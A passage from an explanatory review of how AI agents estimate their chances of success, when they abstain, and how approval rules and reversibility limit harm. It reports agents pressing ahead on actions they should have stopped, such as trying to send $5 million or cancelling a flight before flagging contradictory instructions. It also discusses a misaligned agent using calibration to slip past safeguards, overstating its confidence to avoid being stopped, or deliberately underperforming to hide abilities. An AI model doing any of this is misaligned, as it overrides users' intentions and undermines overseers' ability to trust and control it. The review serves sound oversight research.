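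Agents' estimates are often weakest early in a run, as earlier sections showed, and their early behaviour may not reveal much about whether the run will succeed. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) measured how closely runs followed the standard sequence of tool calls for a task. On this measure, failed and successful runs were statistically indistinguishable until the halfway point and then diverged. Monitoring for such deviations would probably give no useful warning before an irreversible step in the first half. Developers should therefore put irreversible steps late, with tests before them, where the order of the work allows it.

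One way to get a warning in time is to make the agent reconsider an action before it takes effect. In Zhang, Choubey and colleagues' *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the agent states its confidence in each action and explains its doubts. Both stay in its memory so that it doesn't later treat a guess as an established fact. If its confidence is below a threshold, typically set at 80% or higher, the software holds the action and has the agent reconsider it three times in light of those doubts.

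The software then adds up the confidence behind each proposed action and divides by three. If two attempts propose the same edit with 90% and 80% confidence, and the third proposes a different one with 95%, the edits score 0.57 and 0.32. When the best score is still below the threshold, the agent reads the full record of the run and tries again.

This cut the ECE of the agent's final confidence from 0.306 to 0.174 in ALFWorld and from 0.335 to 0.188 in a simulated online store. But the method can't catch a mistake the agent is sure about. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, both agents' average confidence in their first wrong step would have passed an 80% threshold.

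Requiring each step to have at least an 80% chance of success doesn't protect a long plan, since twenty independent steps that just meet that threshold will all succeed only about 1% of the time.

### Do agents hold back when they should?

A good estimate is useful only if the agent acts on it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while acting at random would give at most 25%.

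On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but held back on only 59% of those they shouldn't have. They were no more careful when a task would change something, such as a booking or a file, than when it only involved getting information. Three models tried to send $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because the balance was too low.

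Some agents stopped too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In other tasks, where the problem appeared only during the run, the agent had seen it in a tool's result and carried on in 74% of the failures.

Calibration wouldn't fix all of these failures. An agent can correctly estimate a 99% chance of cancelling the flight even when it shouldn't cancel it. It has to estimate the chance of getting what the user wants, which here is a seat on another plane.

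Agents also seem not to become cautious enough when a safety check is removed. *AURA-Eval* (2026) cut recorded runs off at a risky point and asked 20 models what they would do next. When the researchers removed a check that came before the action took effect, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. In some of these, the model may have chosen the same action as before, which was now unsafe without the check.

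Lin and colleagues describe a rule under which the agent picks the question whose answer would most reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the answer is worth the interruption. Uncertainty matters only if it affects the decision, so an agent should ask which table to delete rather than which of ten shades of blue the user prefers for a button, even if it is less sure about the shade.

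### Who gains from a well-calibrated agent?

Calibration lets people delegate according to risk. If the plans an agent rates 95% likely to succeed do succeed 95% of the time, a developer can let it fix typos alone, have it ask before larger changes, and leave database migrations to a person. If its estimates are inflated, the developer has to check everything or accept unplanned losses.

The same knowledge can help an agent do harm. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed action can lead to detection. An agent that knows which actions will fail can avoid them, which makes it more useful to an attacker. This knowledge would also help a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to judge when it could get past their safeguards.

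Poor calibration might even expose an agent that hides its abilities. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 test questions but predicts that it can answer 90, including those 60. To score 50, it deliberately gets 40 of the 90 wrong, but it then gets only about 33 of the remaining 50 right. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their target score by enough for evaluators to notice, though they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

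An attacker's overconfidence gives defenders only weak protection. By the threshold rule, an overconfident attacker makes more attempts than it should. More of them fail, which helps defenders, but some of the extra attempts succeed. Whether defenders are better off depends on how much they learn from a failed attack and how much damage a successful one does.

Developers can get some of the benefit without teaching the agent anything. They could use past results to correct its stated confidence, or have separate software score its work. People with bad intentions could do the same, but these methods make developers less dependent on the agent's honesty, which matters because a misaligned agent could overstate its confidence to avoid being stopped. The models in the contract experiment mostly acted in line with the numbers they stated, but they had no obvious reason to hide anything.

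### What can stand in for a good estimate?

Some researchers would rather limit the damage an agent can do than rely on its forecasts. Outside checks can stop a bad action even if the agent is certain it is right. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs, some of which contained attacks on the agent. One rule required approval before actions that are hard to undo, and before sending anything out once the agent had read data that might leak. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data.

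That rule would also have interrupted ordinary runs about 1.6 times each. A person who approves many harmless requests may stop reading them carefully, and a model that reviews them may itself be overconfident. So even with checks, we still need to know where a mistake is likely and where a review would help.

Reversible actions reduce the harm from failure. If the loss from undoing a failed plan is only a tenth of the gain from success, the probability of success needed to justify starting falls to 9%, and even a badly overconfident agent does little harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a reversibility ratio for each task, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the run begins, so developers can plan for it. A blunter option is to withhold whole classes of irreversible operations, which Lin and colleagues suggest can limit the worst harm when confidence estimates are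 inaccurate.

Fewer actions are reversible than it seems. According to Waghmare and Sufi, an action can be undone exactly only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message, for example, doesn't fully undo it if people have read it. In one of their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased what someone else had written since. People also disagree about what can be undone. When Sufi, with help from an AI model, reviewed a sample of 148 draft ratings from a set covering 536 tools, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the others became stricter.

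*Short stages*, each followed by a check, keep errors from compounding unnoticed. The earlier plan of twenty independent 95% steps succeeds 36% of the time. If a developer splits it into four stages of five steps, each stage succeeds 77% of the time. With a perfect check after each stage, and the ability to undo and repeat a failed one, the agent finishes correctly after about 26 steps on average. If the check misses a quarter of the failed stages, the finished work is correct only about 75% of the time. Short stages therefore help only where the agent can undo its work, and how much they help depends on how many failures the checks catch.

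Checks at each stage also don't show whether the whole plan is worth starting. If the fourth stage of a database migration is impossible, the agent can pass the first three checks and still leave the developer with a half-migrated database.
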